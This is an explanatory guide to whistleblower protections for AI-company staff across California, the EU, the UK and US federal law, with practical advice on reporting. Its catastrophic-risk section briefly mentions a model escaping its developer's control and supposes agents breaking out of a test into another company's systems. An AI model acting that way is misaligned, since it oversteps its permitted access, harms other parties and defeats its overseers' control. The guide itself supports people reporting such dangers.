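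A covered employee can report a breach of the state's frontier AI law, such as a large developer's failure to follow its own published safety framework. She can also report a danger when nobody has broken a law, but the danger must be specific and substantial and must come from a catastrophic risk. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* reproduces the definition. The risk must be that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of three things:

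- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

These limits leave out some large dangers. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would be too small to qualify, and that hundreds of deaths might not count if they happened in separate incidents. The definition also excludes cyberattacks directed by a person, however damaging. Suppose an employee had foreseen that OpenAI's agents might break out of a test and into another company's systems. The definition covers autonomous cyberattacks, but she might have struggled to show that this one could cause $1 billion in damage.

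Large frontier developers must give covered employees an anonymous way to report these matters. They must also update the reporter every month and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing. Employees can use the channel if they act in good faith, but are protected from retaliation only if they also have reasonable cause for their belief. Writing down the evidence for a concern before reporting it is therefore worthwhile.

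If a developer dismisses a covered employee after her report, she must show that the report probably contributed to the decision. The developer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. She can also ask for an urgent court order, perhaps to get her job back while the case continues. Under the law, as published on FindLaw, the judge must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees, and the order stays in force during an appeal.

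Section 1102.5 protects all employees in California, whether or not SB 53 covers them, if they reasonably believe that someone has broken SB 53 or another law. An earlier version of SB 53 also protected contractors, but a California Assembly analysis lists their removal among the changes to the bill. A critic quoted in the San Francisco Public Press article *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* said that SB 53 protects "only certain people that work in certain parts of an AI company".

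The fine of up to $10,000 for retaliation is tiny for a large frontier developer, which by definition earns more than $500 million a year. A lawsuit would be a stronger deterrent. LawAI also questions whether the authorities could act on some reports, because California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken a law. However, the FTC is now an obvious federal recipient for reports about recent security incidents. In October 2026 it ordered OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about those incidents, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

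#### The European Union

The EU Whistleblower Directive protects a much wider group, including contractors, subcontractors' staff, job applicants and former employees. It also covers colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of the report. SB 53 does not protect relatives, which LawAI considers a serious gap in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI.

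The report must concern a breach of EU law in one of the areas the Directive covers, such as product safety, consumer protection or privacy. Since 2 August 2026, the Directive has also covered breaches of the AI Act. A reasonable suspicion is enough, and the breach need not have happened yet if it is very likely to. If the reporter then suffers a disadvantage at work, the employer has to prove that it acted for a justified reason other than the report. Each country puts the Directive into its own law, so the details vary.

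The reporter may go straight to an authority. Reports about providers of general-purpose models go to the European Commission's AI Office, which opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. The tool accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language, and officials can send follow-up questions without learning the reporter's name. National authorities deal with most other AI systems.

The Directive protects people who go public in some cases, such as when there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, or when nobody has acted on an earlier report in time. OpenAI's appendix for EU staff suggests that an unanswered internal report might be enough in the second case, but the Directive also requires a report to an authority. Someone who relied on the appendix could speak to a journalist too early and lose protection. SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure.

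Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for the most capable models agree to promote a healthy risk culture. The code's examples include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, a yearly reminder of the whistleblowing policy, and no retaliation against workers who give authorities information about large-scale risks. Employees cannot sue their employer for breaking the code, but they can tell the AI Office that a company has broken it.

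#### The United Kingdom

British law protects a worker who reasonably believes that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of the problems in the table. A danger to one person's health or safety is enough, even if no law has been broken. A breach of another country's law also counts, so an evaluator in London could report that her company had broken SB 53.

Telling the employer is the simplest route. A worker can also tell a regulator on an official list if the subject falls within its remit and she reasonably believes the information is substantially true. The Information Commissioner's Office, for instance, deals with personal data. Going to the press is riskier because the conditions are stricter and a tribunal must also find the disclosure reasonable. Someone who loses her job can ask the tribunal to order the employer to keep paying her until the hearing, but she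 must apply within seven days of the dismissal.

#### US federal law

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. For decades, the law has protected federal employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but most private-sector laws cover particular offences. New York's law comes closer to what AI staff need, because it covers reports of such dangers at private companies and protects contractors as well as employees.

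Securities law would cover an AI company that misled investors about the safety of its products, but an employee's protection can depend on whether they report to the SEC before the company retaliates. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), a vice-president had told senior managers about suspected securities violations, and the company dismissed him before he contacted the SEC. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that he could not use the Dodd-Frank Act's protection, because it covers only people who have reported to the SEC. The older Sarbanes-Oxley Act still protects employees of listed companies who report internally, but it does not offer double back pay, as Dodd-Frank does, and generally gives employees only 180 days to complain.

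### The bills before Congress

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill part of this gap. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced it in May 2025. It would protect people who report a breach of federal law on AI, a security weakness that could let someone steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. They could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their boss, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, and those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double the lost pay. The bill offers no reward for reporting.

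Sources differ on whether the original bill covers contractors. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes them as covered, while Sayidali and colleagues say a later version added them. Grassley and a Democratic colleague proposed that version in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues support the whistleblower bill but argue that it does not yet address every pressure that keeps AI staff quiet. One of them, Karl Koch, leads AIWI, which campaigns for such laws.

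In late September 2026 Senator Chuck Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The attempt failed. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Grassley's bill was still pending on 5 November. It has support from both parties, and *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, records a letter from 22 groups to the chairman of the committee responsible for it.

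If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers and have promised closer oversight of AI companies, but that doesn't guarantee a vote on the bill. Until it becomes law, people who report concerns can't rely on it for protection.

Congress could also weaken the protection that California already offers. A draft federal law published in June 2026 would, for three years, override state laws on how companies build AI models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the office of Representative Lori Trahan, one of the draft's two authors, said federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. If Congress cancelled SB 53's duties on developers but kept its whistleblower section, employees would have fewer breaches to report.

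Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), citing Politico, report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the package's section on frontier models so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. They add that her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. No override had become law by then, so SB 53 still applied.

### Three people under these laws

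The evaluator who finds a skipped test, the engineer with the voice-copying tool and the labeller who sees medical records would have very different protection.

| Person | California | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluator at a large frontier developer | Yes | Yes, if she reasonably suspects a breach of the AI Act | Probably |
| Product engineer at an ordinary software company | Only if she reasonably suspects a breach of law | Only if she reasonably suspects a breach of EU law | Possibly |
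| Labeller at an outside firm | Yes as an employee, no as a freelancer | Yes | Probably, unless she is truly self-employed |

The evaluator should describe the skipped test as a breach of the company's safety framework, which makes it a suspected violation of SB 53. She then needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that the framework required the test and nobody ran it. If she instead reported that the model might help people with cyberattacks, the company could reply that human-directed attacks don't count as a catastrophic risk. She can mention the cyberattack risk as well, but should not rely on it. A new employee with the same evidence but no safety duties could still report the breach under section 1102.5.

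The engineer has the least protection in California, because SB 53 applies only to frontier developers and the plan to release the tool breaks no law. Her position would change if the company advertised a "verified consent" system that was only a tick box. She could then reasonably suspect that the company was deceiving customers and report this to the FTC. In the EU, she could look for a breach of the AI Act's duty to mark AI-generated audio as artificial, although marking alone would not stop fraudsters from using the tool.

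British law might protect the engineer if she disclosed her actual concern. It covers disclosures that tend to show that someone is likely to commit a crime, even if that person isn't the employer. She would need reasonable grounds to think fraud was probable, not just possible, so evidence that criminals had misused a similar tool would help.

The labeller's protection depends on her contract and where she works. If a Californian firm employs her, section 1102.5 bars the firm from dismissing her for reporting a suspected privacy breach, even if its client committed the breach. However, she may have no claim against the client if it asks the firm to take her off the project. In the EU, she could report directly to a data protection authority, and the Directive would protect her even as a contractor. A labeller in another country may have to rely on local law, even if the model's developer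 is in California.

### Whether to report inside first

Campaigners disagree with many employers about whether people should report internally first. The National Whistleblower Center, an American non-profit, advises people to generally avoid internal channels, especially if the company's lawyers handle the reports, while OpenAI strongly encourages its staff to use internal channels.

Campaigners often support their advice with the SEC figures that AIWI cites, in which people who first reported internally made up 95% of retaliation cases and 75% of successful whistleblowers. It is tempting to combine these figures to compare the risks:

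(0.95 ÷ 0.75) ÷ (0.05 ÷ 0.25) = 1.27 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 6.3

The 75% covers only people who took a case to the SEC and succeeded. It leaves out anyone who told a manager and never contacted the SEC, including those whose companies fixed the problem. The figures therefore don't establish that people who report internally first are about six times as likely to suffer retaliation, although they appear to. That would follow if 75% of all the people who could have become retaliation cases had reported internally first.

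In an invented example, 10,000 people report wrongdoing, 9,600 of them internally first and 400 directly to the SEC. Retaliation follows in 95 cases from the first group and 5 from the second. The SEC later rewards 40 people, 30 of whom had reported internally first. Both of the campaigners' figures are then correct, since 95% of the retaliation cases and 75% of the successful SEC cases involve people who reported internally first. But reporting internally first is slightly safer in this example, with a retaliation risk of 0.99% (95 in 9,600), compared with 1.25% (5 in 400) for going straight to the SEC.

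The result depends almost entirely on the share of all reporters who go to their employer first:

| Share of all reporters who report internally first | Risk compared with going straight outside |
|---|---|
| 75% | 6.3 times as high |
| 90% | 2.1 times as high |
| 95% | The same |
| 98% | 0.4 times as high |

The share of whistleblowers who report to their employer is probably higher than the SEC's figure of 75%, because that figure leaves out everyone who reported only to their employer. Nobody has published this share for AI companies.

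The 95% figure also has problems. Elsewhere, AIWI cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which internal whistleblowers made up over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws, a different and apparently much broader set of cases. The figures also don't show which report caused the retaliation. An engineer might tell her manager in March and the SEC in May, then be fired in June when the company learns about the SEC report. She would count as having reported internally first, although the company fired her for the outside report.

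A better study would follow people from the day they first reported a concern and compare cases of similar seriousness. Until one exists, the figures support only the claim that many people who suffered retaliation had told their employer first.

Reporting internally has clear advantages when the people in charge are honest but poorly informed. They may be able to fix a fault the same day, while an authority could take months to understand it. The law may also favour reporting internally first. New York, for example, generally expects employees to make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body, with exceptions such as imminent danger.

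Reporting outside the company first makes more sense when the person who would receive an internal report is involved in the wrongdoing, someone is likely to destroy evidence, or a previous report led to punishment. In securities cases, *Digital Realty* is another reason to contact the SEC early. An employee can sometimes report to her company and an authority on the same day, which gives the company a chance to fix the problem without leaving her dependent on its response.

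### Preparing to report outside the company

The best time to see a lawyer is before the first high-stakes internal report, not after a dismissal. The lawyer should be independent of the company and have experience of whistleblower cases, because the right answer can depend on small details such as whether a contractor legally counts as an employee. Useful questions include:

- Which law would protect this report, and does it cover people in my position?
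- Who should receive it, and does the order matter?
- What could I lose under my contract or equity agreement?
- Which documents may I keep or show you?
- How long do I have to complain if the company retaliates?

A lawyer should read any exit agreement before an employee signs it, because a severance offer may come with a non-disparagement clause. SB 53 adds no requirement that outside authorities keep an employee's identity secret, so she may want to ask how they will handle her name before giving it. A lawyer can often make the first contact without naming her.

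Several organisations help people who cannot afford a lawyer or don't know one. AIWI's Contact Hub connects staff at AI companies with specialist non-profits and free legal help, and AIWI offers grants to AI whistleblowers. Psst.org supports whistleblowers in the technology industry. The National Whistleblower Center helps people in the United States, Whistleblower-Netzwerk helps people in Germany, and the charity Protect runs a free advice line in Britain. It is safer to contact them from a personal device that is not on the company's network.

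While waiting for advice, an employee can keep a dated record of what she saw, whom she told and how they responded. A useful entry is short and factual:

> At 2:10 pm on 3 June, in the launch meeting, I told the product director that the release record for model 7.2 had no cyberattack test result. He said the team would run the test after launch. Two evaluators were also there. On 5 June my manager removed me from the weekly launch meeting without giving a reason.

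The second half of the entry matters because she would need evidence of retaliation as well as of the danger. She can usually keep her own copies of her contract, pay records and equity agreement. Technical details belong in the company's systems, so she only needs to note where to find them.

Copying confidential documents is much riskier, even for someone with a strong case. US trade secret law gives people immunity if they disclose a secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of law. This would help the evaluator with the skipped test more than the engineer whose company is acting legally. The immunity doesn't permit anyone to open files they aren't allowed to see or to download a whole folder in case it proves useful. The EU Directive is less strict about how a reporter obtained information, but doesn't protect her if obtaining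 it was itself a crime, such as hacking. If a document seems essential, the lawyer can advise whether to copy it or let an authority demand it.

An employee may also need technical advice from someone outside the company. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets people anonymously put questions to independent experts they help choose. The question should leave out confidential information, so instead of describing her employer's model, the evaluator could ask, "If a developer tests a model for cyberattack skills only without internet access, what could the test miss?" The expert may say that the missing test matters less than she feared, or point out a risk she hadn't considered. If she still decides to report, she can explain the danger more clearly to an official who has never seen the model.
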